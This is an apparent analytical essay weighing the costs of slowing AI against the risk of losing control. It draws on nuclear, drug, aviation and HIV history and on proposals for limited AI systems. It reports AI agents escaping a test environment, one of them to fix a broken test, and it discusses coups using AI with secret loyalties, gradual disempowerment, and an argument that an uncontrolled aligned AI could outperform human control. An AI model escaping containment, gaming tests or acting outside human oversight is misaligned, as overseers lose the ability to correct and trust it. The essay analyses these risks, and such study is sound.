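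That estimate is too high. At the current rate, about 620 million people die of all causes in ten years. The number will rise as populations age, but not to a billion, and AI could not have prevented all of those deaths. If it could have prevented half of them, and patients got its treatments a full ten years late, the delay would lead to about 310 million deaths. This is still an enormous number, and Barnett's argument doesn't depend on the larger one.

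One critic objected separately to Barnett's word "harm", arguing that failing to help people is different from harming them. A patient can sue the factory whose pollution gave her cancer, but she cannot sue a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or an official who refused the scientist a grant. The critic wanted Barnett to say that a pause has a cost rather than that it does harm, because people demand a stronger justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to prevent harm.

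Barnett replied with the example of someone who stops a life-saving operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. Most people would say the gunman harmed the patient. Barnett argued that a government that forbids companies to speed up medicine is more like the gunman than like the scientist who retires, because it uses force to block help that others are willing to give. The critic then conceded that a patient who dies has been harmed, but maintained that the disease, not the regulator, is responsible.

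Barnett has the stronger argument here, since a ban does interfere with willing providers, but his example leaves out the reason for the ban. If the operation might release a gas that kills everyone in the hospital, a guard who stopped it would still deprive the patient of a chance to live, but few people would compare him to the gunman. Whether stopping an AI project is more like the gunman's act or the guard's depends on how dangerous the project is. Barnett acknowledges that his case for acceleration depends in large part on the risk being low. Whether the effect of a ban is called a "harm" or a "cost" affects who has to justify themselves, but not how many people would die under either policy.

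People can accept that control slows progress and still favor slowing down. *The costs of caution* says that faster AI might be the best chance for grandparents in their nineties to live more than a few more years, but still supports slowing down because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seems too high.

### Nuclear power

Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the United States never came close. Andreessen calls holding back nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime" and blames it on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should restrict activities that might do serious harm, even without proof that they do.

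American reactors became much more expensive while safety rules were tightening. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the construction costs of 107 US plants. Most technologies get cheaper as companies build more of them, but the cost of a nuclear plant more than doubled each time total US nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants that shared a reactor design. In three of the four standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

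To find out why, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government database attributed these increases to rapid growth in safety rules, repeated redesign to meet them, and low worker morale. This supports the view that rules delayed the benefits.

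The study then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight structure of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from safety measures that directly interfered with construction, such as inspections that interrupted the work. Safety's true share could be larger, because engineers also redesigned the building partly for safety, making its steel shell five times as thick. But the building may not be typical, since its direct cost was only 3–4% of the cost of a plant.

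Poor management contributed too. Interviews with workers showed that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. MIT News's summary of the research described changes in safety rules as only one of many factors.

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 also played a part. It killed nobody directly, but the amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, and US companies then started almost no new plants for decades. One can read this slowdown as an overreaction by regulators, or as the result of an accident that better safety would have prevented. Costs had been rising before 1979, so the accident cannot explain all of the increase.

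The evidence about deaths is clearer for Germany, which shut more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to compare what happened with what would probably have happened had the reactors stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers estimate that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

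The best-known number from this research, 1,100 extra deaths a year, comes from an early version of the study, reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In that version, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year, well above the range they later published, so the death count may also be too high.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and replaced their power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses differences in prices between regions and over time to estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest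 cities, where 28% of the population lived. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total was about 4,600. For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that the evacuation around the plant caused 1,232 deaths.

The German and Japanese studies are strong evidence that excessive caution can kill people, and that these deaths attract little attention. They also show how an accident can set back a technology, since Germany changed course because of a disaster in Japan. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company that ran the plant. Stricter control before 2011 might have prevented the accident, the evacuation and the shutdown, and saved the people who died in the cold.

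Both countries also closed plants that were already running, so their experience is a good guide to what is lost by banning something useful, but less so to what is lost by testing something before people rely on it.

### Medicines

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, including missing and shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies before its makers withdrew it from most markets in 1961 and 1962. The United States escaped most of the damage because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe.

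Thalidomide gave Congress the votes to pass a stricter drug law in 1962. Previously, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA raised no objection within a fixed period. The new law made companies wait for the FDA's approval and prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. But Kelsey had already stopped thalidomide under the old law, and requiring proof that it worked would not have kept it off the market, because it was an effective sedative.

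The economist Sam Peltzman measured the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Using data from the earlier period, Peltzman modelled how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and the model predicted that the old rate would have continued without the law. He found little sign that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and judged that it left patients worse off overall, by as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would have.

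Other evidence suggests the effect was smaller. The number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, before the law passed. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something other than the law was therefore making drugs harder to find, though the law probably made the decline steeper.

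Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits of the 1962 law, which required the FDA to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 actually worked. The FDA found roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for these drugs, and some had presumably taken them instead of something better. Britain's greater speed was also sometimes a disadvantage. Britain allowed the heart drug practolol in 1970, and the manufacturer withdrew it a few years later because it had damaged patients' eyes, blinding some of them. American patients were better off waiting for practolol, but they also had to wait for similar drugs that turned out to be safe and effective.

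A later reform shows that regulators can reduce delay without giving up control. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and it made decisions faster under the same legal standards. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. To allow for mistaken approvals, they counted the harm from every drug the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons, which came to at most 56,000 years of life lost. The old delays had led to deaths, as critics of the FDA had said, but much of that harm came from a shortage of staff, and the FDA didn't have to abandon its tests to reduce it.

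### Aviation

Flying is the best example of a technology that grew enormously under strict safety rules. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight would die in an accident or attack. (Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is not Matthew Barnett.) The risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, or about 39 times lower.

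The number of airline passengers grew from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. If flying had stayed as dangerous as it was around 1970, nearly 13,000 passengers would have died in 2019. At the more recent rate, the number is about 330. The industry probably could not have grown so much with a fatal crash every few days.

Supporters of strict rules can say that certification, pilot training and public investigation of every serious crash made passengers willing to fly. The history of the Boeing 737 MAX supports their argument. US regulators had let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the aircraft's safety approval. Two 737 MAX jets crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the regulators then grounded the model for 20 months. Weak control delayed the aircraft much longer than a careful review of its faulty software would have.

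The other reading is that engineers deserve most of the credit for safer flying. Jet engines, radar and better navigation would have made flying safer under almost any rules, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Some rules also blocked progress. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise, and the ban lasted more than 50 years. Safety figures alone are not enough to separate the effects of better rules and better machines, because both improved together everywhere.

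Airline deregulation in the United States helps to separate the effects of different kinds of rules. In 1978 the government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept its safety regulation. Fares fell, traffic grew, and flying continued to get safer. Removing rules brought large benefits in this case, but those rules had nothing to do with safety.

Aviation and nuclear power both had strict regulators, yet only aviation kept growing, so the amount of regulation cannot fully explain why nuclear power did not. One difference is that manufacturers build hundreds of nearly identical aircraft in factories and can apply the lessons of one crash to all of them. Builders constructed each American reactor on site, often while the rules were changing, and had to redo finished work.

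### Where the comparison with AI fails

After each of these accidents, people could still investigate, withdraw the product and change the rules, although this did not help the dead or the children thalidomide injured. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX, and the aircraft could not prevent it. If a mistake with superintelligence were final, as Tegmark fears, no one would be able to investigate it and change the rules, which is how flying became safe.

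The studies of Germany and Japan compare the deaths caused by caution with the deaths from an accident of limited size, and the FDA study makes the same comparison in years of life. Such comparisons often favour speed because the harm from a mistake is limited and then stops. These historical studies can't show whether speed is better when the harm might not stop, and none of the researchers suggested that they could.

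Supporters of faster AI can answer that most AI accidents so far have been recoverable. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in 2026 did damage, but people shut them down. For systems like those, the record of medicines and aviation is a fair guide, and it suggests that slow approval can cause more deaths than it prevents. The comparison fails if people can no longer shut a system down, and nobody can say with confidence at what point that would happen.

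Regulators also knew what to look for in the older technologies. A drug trial can show whether patients recover, and investigators can find out from wreckage why an aircraft crashed. No lab has a test that shows whether people would keep control of a superintelligence. This favours the critics of delay, because a rule that requires proof of control might hold AI up for much longer than the 1962 law held up new drugs, when companies at least knew how to run a trial.

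Because AI has so many uses, delaying it could also do more harm than a drug regulator's mistake, which holds back one treatment. If medicine, energy and economic growth all came to depend on general AI, a rule that stopped it could hold back all three.

How much a rule slows progress depends on whether it can separate dangerous AI from the rest. Another commenter on *The costs of caution* argues that caution about large language models need not delay many of the AI applications people look forward to, such as autonomous vehicles, because they don't resemble language models. But one participant in the same discussion warns that a specialised biology system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would already threaten civilisation.

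## The case for relying on limited AI systems

If rules could separate dangerous AI from the rest, people might be able to build only the systems that are easy to control and still get most of the benefits. Supporters of this view think the danger comes from a particular combination of abilities, and that medicine, energy and economic growth can advance a long way without that combination. Harari and some other signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence hold a version of this view. Supporters disagree about which limits on a system matter most.

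### Services instead of a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people value AI for the tasks it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and that separate AI services could do them all. A translation system, one of his examples, takes in a text, produces another and stops. It could be better than any human translator, and draw on a deep knowledge of history and chemistry, without having any use for money or power.

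Drexler calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services". Together the services could do everything people expect of AGI, because one of them would develop new services. The limits apply to each component. A translation system, for example, doesn't rewrite itself. Developers use other AI systems to build the next version and can test it before anyone relies on it. They can also restrict what information a component receives and keeps, and have independent systems criticise its proposals.

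Drexler applied this model to a well-known worry about using AI to end disease. Nate Soares had pointed out that telling a superintelligence to cure cancer doesn't rule out its stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody needs to give one system the whole job. Some systems would model tumours, and others would run experiments or compare research proposals. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutional rules often already require.

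He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. Services that can build any kind of AI can also build unsafe agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. Comprehensive services would remove much of the reason to build a superintelligent agent, but they would also make one easier to build.

### Keeping three properties apart

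In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes one plan for preventing this. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at intellectual tasks). An auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is intelligent, but none has all three properties. Aguirre calls systems like these "Tool AI". Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he thinks they would take major efforts to manage. He would stop anyone from building a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

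To enforce this, governments would cap the computation that goes into an AI system, which is practical because only a few companies make the specialised chips. The cap would start at 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations in total, more than any system had used when Aguirre wrote, and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second while a system runs. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even without negligence. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could guarantee control of it.

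Aguirre admits that computation is only a rough guide to danger, and he suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it is narrow and passive. He also expects the caps to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and developers learn to do more with less computation.

Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI, because the world already has millions of talented people who could achieve far more with better tools. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and that "almost everyone" will still benefit.

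Many people who are old or ill now would not live through a 20-year wait for AGI. At the current death rate, some 1.2 billion people would die in that time, about 15% of the world's population. The deaths that count against Aguirre's plan are those that AGI could have prevented and AI tools could not, and nobody knows how many there would be.

### Prediction without goals

The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would build AI that does not pursue goals at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. A researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, get an answer of 30% with reasons, and decide whether to test it. The probabilities could also help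 people choose which experiment to run next, so science would not need AI agents.

Current training methods may give AI systems goals by accident. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people pursuing their own aims, and developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a different method in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It would record most text as a claim that somebody made, so a sentence such as "I must survive" would be evidence about its author and not a pattern to copy. Training would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. A system rewarded whenever its published election forecasts came true, for example, might learn to make forecasts that sway voters. A system that learns only to explain a fixed set of data would have no such incentive.

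The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and the training does not reward that. In a simplified example, if a disaster required 20 specific errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>. But errors can share a cause, which would make the true chance much higher. The strength of the proof therefore depends on whether its assumptions about training hold in practice.

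The researchers list requirements for labelling the text but give no complete algorithm for it. Their safety argument doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it doesn't rule out people building a predictor into an agent. A simple program could repeatedly ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, then take that action. The combined system would pursue the goal even if the predictor had none. To guard against this, the design includes a check that estimates the harm an action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high, but whoever runs the system has to leave the check in place.

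LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for researchers and computing infrastructure, and describes Scientist AI as a system for monitoring and constraining AI agents. If that becomes its main use, Scientist AI would make agents safer without replacing them, and most of the benefits would still come from the agents.

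### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (2025). He wants faster technological progress, especially in technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help people do harm, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software.

Better defences could limit the damage from an AI system that escapes, though they don't limit any particular system. The agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment in 2026 could have done less if the companies they reached had had better security. Defences also have other benefits, since a vaccine saves lives whether or not anyone loses control of AI. The weakness of this approach is that many technologies help both sides, as when an AI system that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's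 owner.

According to Coinlive, Buterin would not only rely on defence but also make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for it, and create a global "soft pause" that works through industrial AI hardware.

### What AlphaFold has done for medicine

The best evidence for limited systems is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does in the body and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, and in a blind test in 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results. DeepMind and its partners have since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many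 as scientists had determined by experiment. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold is far better than people at one task and cannot act autonomously. Aguirre notes that it needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI released in 2023. His caps would not affect a system like AlphaFold.

Researchers use the predicted structures to study how mutations cause disease, to design vaccines and to look for drugs. In 2023, for example, Feng Ren and colleagues reported using an AlphaFold structure to find a compound that attaches to a protein involved in liver cancer. It took them 30 days, and they had to make only seven compounds.

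But no regulator is known to have approved a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction. A protein's shape doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient or whether the drug will harm other parts of the body, and trials take years. AlphaFold therefore shows that a limited system can solve a major scientific problem, but not yet that limited systems can end a disease. The delay doesn't favor general agents, because any drug they discovered would need the same trials.

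### Diagnosis with a general model

Microsoft's research on diagnosis supports a different kind of limit. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. A doctor or AI system began with a few sentences about a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. One language model with the full case file supplied the answers and test results, and another judged the diagnosis using criteria that doctors had written.

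In a system called MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests and one checks the quality of the work. The most accurate version gave the correct diagnosis in 85.5% of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 19.9%.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. The researchers also told them not to use search engines or other outside resources, partly because the original cases are online. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, but this doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those cases than on the full set. The test included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would wrongly diagnose them with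 a disease. The study doesn't show how the system would perform in an ordinary clinic.

Without the panel, OpenAI's general model o3 scored 78.6%. o3 alone therefore achieved about nine tenths of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors. The panel did more to cut costs than to raise accuracy. One version scored 79.9% while ordering about $2,400 of care per case, compared with $7,850 for o3 alone.

For this reason, the study is poor evidence for training AI on a narrow range of tasks but better evidence for restricting what a general model may do. MAI-DxO could ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, and it performed very well within those limits. In Aguirre's terms, it was general and intelligent but had little autonomy, which puts it among the systems he would allow but manage carefully.

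### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that restricting autonomy gives up too much. He expects tools to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. It can also choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem, so it can learn faster than a system that has only the data people give it.

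People might also turn a tool into an agent because the tool advised it. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses all the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most powerful, so the best plan could be to let it act. The person could refuse, but they would knowingly be choosing a worse plan.

A more serious problem is that developers may be unable to keep AI systems limited. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio shares this concern about current training, so he wants a new method and not just new restrictions on existing models.

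The largest research results of 2026 came from general models working as agents, as Gwern's argument would predict. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down and reach infinite speed. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof.

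This is strong evidence that agents are better at mathematics, but weaker evidence about medicine. Software can check a formal proof quickly, so thousands of agents can make attempts and throw away the failures. Biologists have no equivalent check for a new drug. People directing AI also achieved a similar but stronger result. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can break down with no outside force.

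The Navier–Stokes agents also needed much less freedom than their number suggests. They had to plan and divide up the work, but they produced a proof that people could inspect before using it. Drexler could reasonably call this a service. However, it is difficult to make sure that agents stay within such limits, and other OpenAI agents exceeded them that same year.

Even if limited systems work well, rivals without limits may be faster, as Suleyman concedes. Drexler thinks the pressure to hand important decisions to AI is weaker than it looks, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. He accepts, though, that people will let AI act alone where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading.

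Human approval delays a project proportionally more when the rest of the work is fast. If agents can finish a piece of software in one hour, eight hours of human review make the job nine times as long. An extra month of review adds less than 1% to ten years of drug testing. Limited systems should therefore be most competitive in medicine and in building power plants, where physical work takes up most of the time. They are at the greatest disadvantage in software, including AI research. A company that removed human review from its AI research could build better AI sooner and then use it in every other field.

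### What would settle the disagreement

Let r be the value that limited systems would deliver as a share of what unrestricted agents would deliver if people kept control of them. If losing control has zero value, as in the simple model of expected benefit, limited systems are the better choice when

r × (chance of keeping control with limited systems) > (chance of keeping control with unrestricted agents).

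If those chances are 95% and 70%, for example, limited systems are better if they deliver more than about 74% of the value. Aguirre expects them to deliver a high share, while Gwern's argument implies that the share is low and will fall as agents improve.

The most useful finding would be a measurement of r on a complete problem from one of the three goals. Two groups of researchers could look for treatments for the same diseases with the same budget and time. One group would use AI systems that answer questions or carry out steps that a person has approved, and the other would use general agents that plan and run the research themselves. The measure of success would be how many of each group's treatments work in patients. AlphaFold and the Navier–Stokes proof can't provide this comparison, because they solved different problems in different fields.

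If the group with limited systems found nine treatments for every ten that the agents found, most people who worry about control would have little reason to accept the extra risk of using agents. If it found only one for every ten, choosing limited systems would mean giving up most of the benefits. Yudkowsky and Soares would still choose limited systems, because they put the chance of keeping control of a superintelligence near zero. Someone who thought that chance was 70% would not.

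The researchers would also have to check that the limited systems stayed limited. A high value of r would mean little if the systems achieved it by becoming agents. LawZero could provide an early test by showing whether a Scientist AI can predict the results of experiments as well as general agents can, and whether it does so without goals of its own.

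## The case that human control is not enough, or not needed

Limiting what AI systems can do does not determine who directs them. A drug-discovery tool that always stays within its limits still works on the diseases its owner chooses, and the owner sets the price of the drugs. People could therefore keep control of AI without ending disease or poverty, because those in control may not be the ones who are sick or poor. Control may also be unnecessary, because an AI system whose goals already match people's might end disease, extreme poverty and energy scarcity without it, and do so better than governments that can't agree.

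### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, but the commandos they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Tom Davidson and colleagues argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A president could replace soldiers with AI systems loyal to him rather than to a constitution. An executive at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems the army later buys, and those systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. A few people at a leading company could also keep the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design to themselves, so that nobody else could resist them.

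All these plots depend on obedient AI systems. Better control methods would therefore make a coup easier, unless they also restrain the people who give the orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks, and to let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. They also want several independent institutions to have access to the most powerful systems.

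A human coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily have other people monitor it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would be its best opportunity to act on them.

Some safety measures make concentration of power more likely. Letting only a few licensed companies build advanced AI makes the systems easier to supervise, but it also means that anyone planning a coup would have fewer people to win over or replace. Wide access, by contrast, lets more people remove the safeguards.

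A dictator with obedient AI might still cure diseases, if only to protect himself. And if AI made the economy many times larger, its owners could end extreme poverty with a small part of their income, but they would have fewer reasons to do so. Governments and companies now benefit from healthy, educated people, who do better work and pay more tax. If AI did the work, the owners would share only out of kindness, habit or fear of revolt, and an AI army would remove much of that fear.

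### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose their influence without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to run them. As AI takes over the work, that need disappears, and people's influence can shrink even if every AI system follows its instructions.

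Most people get their income from wages, and companies make what those people can afford to buy. If AI does most of the work, wages make up less of the economy, and companies earn more by selling to AI businesses and their owners. Developing a treatment for a disease that affects poor people then becomes a worse investment than building a data centre, even though nobody intends the patients to die.

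A similar change could happen in government. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less to fear from a strike, and automated security forces would not side with protesters. Such a state might look efficient and even benevolent. It could pay everyone a generous income, but people would depend for that income on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

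In the past, a society whose beliefs left its people too weak or too few to work tended to lose out to its rivals, which limited the spread of such beliefs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post responding to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that this limit would disappear once human labour became obsolete. Ideas that were bad for people could then spread without making a society less productive.

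Each step would look sensible to the person taking it. A company that kept its human managers could lose to one that didn't, and a country that protected their jobs could fall behind others. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even if AI systems are aligned to particular people or groups, civilisation could still head towards outcomes no one wants, probably "growth for growth's sake". People could still switch off any single system, but switching off all of them might stop the supply of food.

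There are some good objections to this forecast. People could own shares in AI companies, or vote for taxes on them while their votes still count. AI systems aligned with their users could also warn people that they are losing influence and suggest what to do about it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Millions of people who had lost their incomes might well interrupt it by electing hostile governments or blocking data centres.

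Many oil states have been corrupt or authoritarian, but Norway put much of its oil income into a public fund and remained a democracy. It already had strong courts, parties and unions when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. This suggests that institutions can keep wealth shared if they are in place before the wealth arrives. However, Norway still needed its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither their work nor their taxes.

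### Drugs that existed but did not reach patients

HIV drugs worked and were fully under human control, yet most people who needed them went without. At a conference in Vancouver in 1996, researchers reported that a combination of antiretroviral drugs, which stop the virus from multiplying, could turn HIV from a fatal disease into a chronic condition. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports that patent holders charged $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. In 2000, only one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa had access to treatment.

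The drugs cost far less than that to make. In early 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of three of them for $350 a year, when the patent holders' lowest announced price for it was about $1,000. Cipla could do this because India didn't grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) reports that competition among manufacturers then cut the price of standard treatment to almost $50 within ten years.

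HIV treatment faced obstacles besides price. United Nations agencies, academics and donors argued for spending the money on prevention instead. Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, so nurses had to learn to do most of the work. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government was slow to provide the drugs. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Mbeki's government was democratically elected, so spreading power among voters does not guarantee good decisions either.

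HIV treatment spread slowly even after prices fell. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* (2005) cites a World Health Organization estimate that six million people could benefit from the drugs immediately, while about 300,000 were getting them. *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026), from the United Nations programme UNAIDS, reports that annual deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004, eight years after the Vancouver conference, and were still about 570,000 in 2025. It also reports that 7.6 million people worldwide were on treatment in 2010 and 32.1 million in 2025, or 78% of everyone with HIV. If scientists discovered a cure in 2030 and it spread as slowly as HIV treatment, more than a fifth of patients would still be waiting for it in 2059.

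Patents can fairly be defended in rich countries on the grounds that high prices paid for the research, and that without patents there might have been fewer drugs to share. This defence is weaker in Africa, where hardly anyone could pay the full price. It is also weaker for stavudine, an HIV drug that Yale University researchers developed. 't Hoen and colleagues report that the generic version in South Africa cost 34 times less than the branded one, but the patent prevented its use there. Yale renegotiated its licence in 2001, under pressure from students, researchers and campaigners.

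Patients eventually got HIV drugs because nobody controlled the whole system. Cipla could manufacture them without the patent holders' permission. Activists could protest, and drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa's plan for cheaper medicines after a worldwide outcry. In November 2001, World Trade Organization members agreed that countries could interpret patent rules to protect public health. If one company or state controlled the only AI able to design and make new medicines, patients would have no alternative supplier like Cipla.

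The same history is also evidence against the bleakest version of the argument about power, that powerful people share only with those they need. From 2003, the United States and other donors paid for the HIV treatment of millions of Africans whose labour and taxes they did not need. But such generosity can fade, and international funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025.

Newer drugs are also reaching people slowly. Lenacapavir, a long-acting injection, prevented every HIV infection among the women who received it in a trial published in 2024. The website Positively Positive (2026) reports that it had reached just over 6,000 people in five African countries by the end of March 2026. UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive drugs.

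### An aligned AI that nobody controls

If an AI system's aims are right, the power to redirect it is mostly a power to make it do something worse, and the people who hold that power have interests of their own. This is the best argument that ending disease, extreme poverty and energy scarcity doesn't require human control. For example, people made all the decisions that kept HIV drugs from patients. If an AI system in 1996 had cared equally about everyone with HIV, and had been able to run factories and clinics, it would have started making cheap pills that year, regardless of what patent holders, donors or President Mbeki thought.

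In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) says that both kinds of takeover are serious risks, but he thinks future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. He argues that current models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people, and that people are more often rewarded for behaving badly. But he adds that later models will get more training for economic output, which could make them less nice.

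Even if AI systems have better values than people on average, those that seize power might have worse values than people who do. This objection appears in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but we are much less certain about the values of future AI, and a takeover is a sign of bad values. For example, suppose people's values average 5 out of 10 and mostly fall between 4 and 6, while our guesses about AI average 6 and mostly fall between 3 and 9. If scores follow a bell curve and only those who score below 3 would seize power, the people who seize it would average about 2.6 and the AI systems about 1.4.

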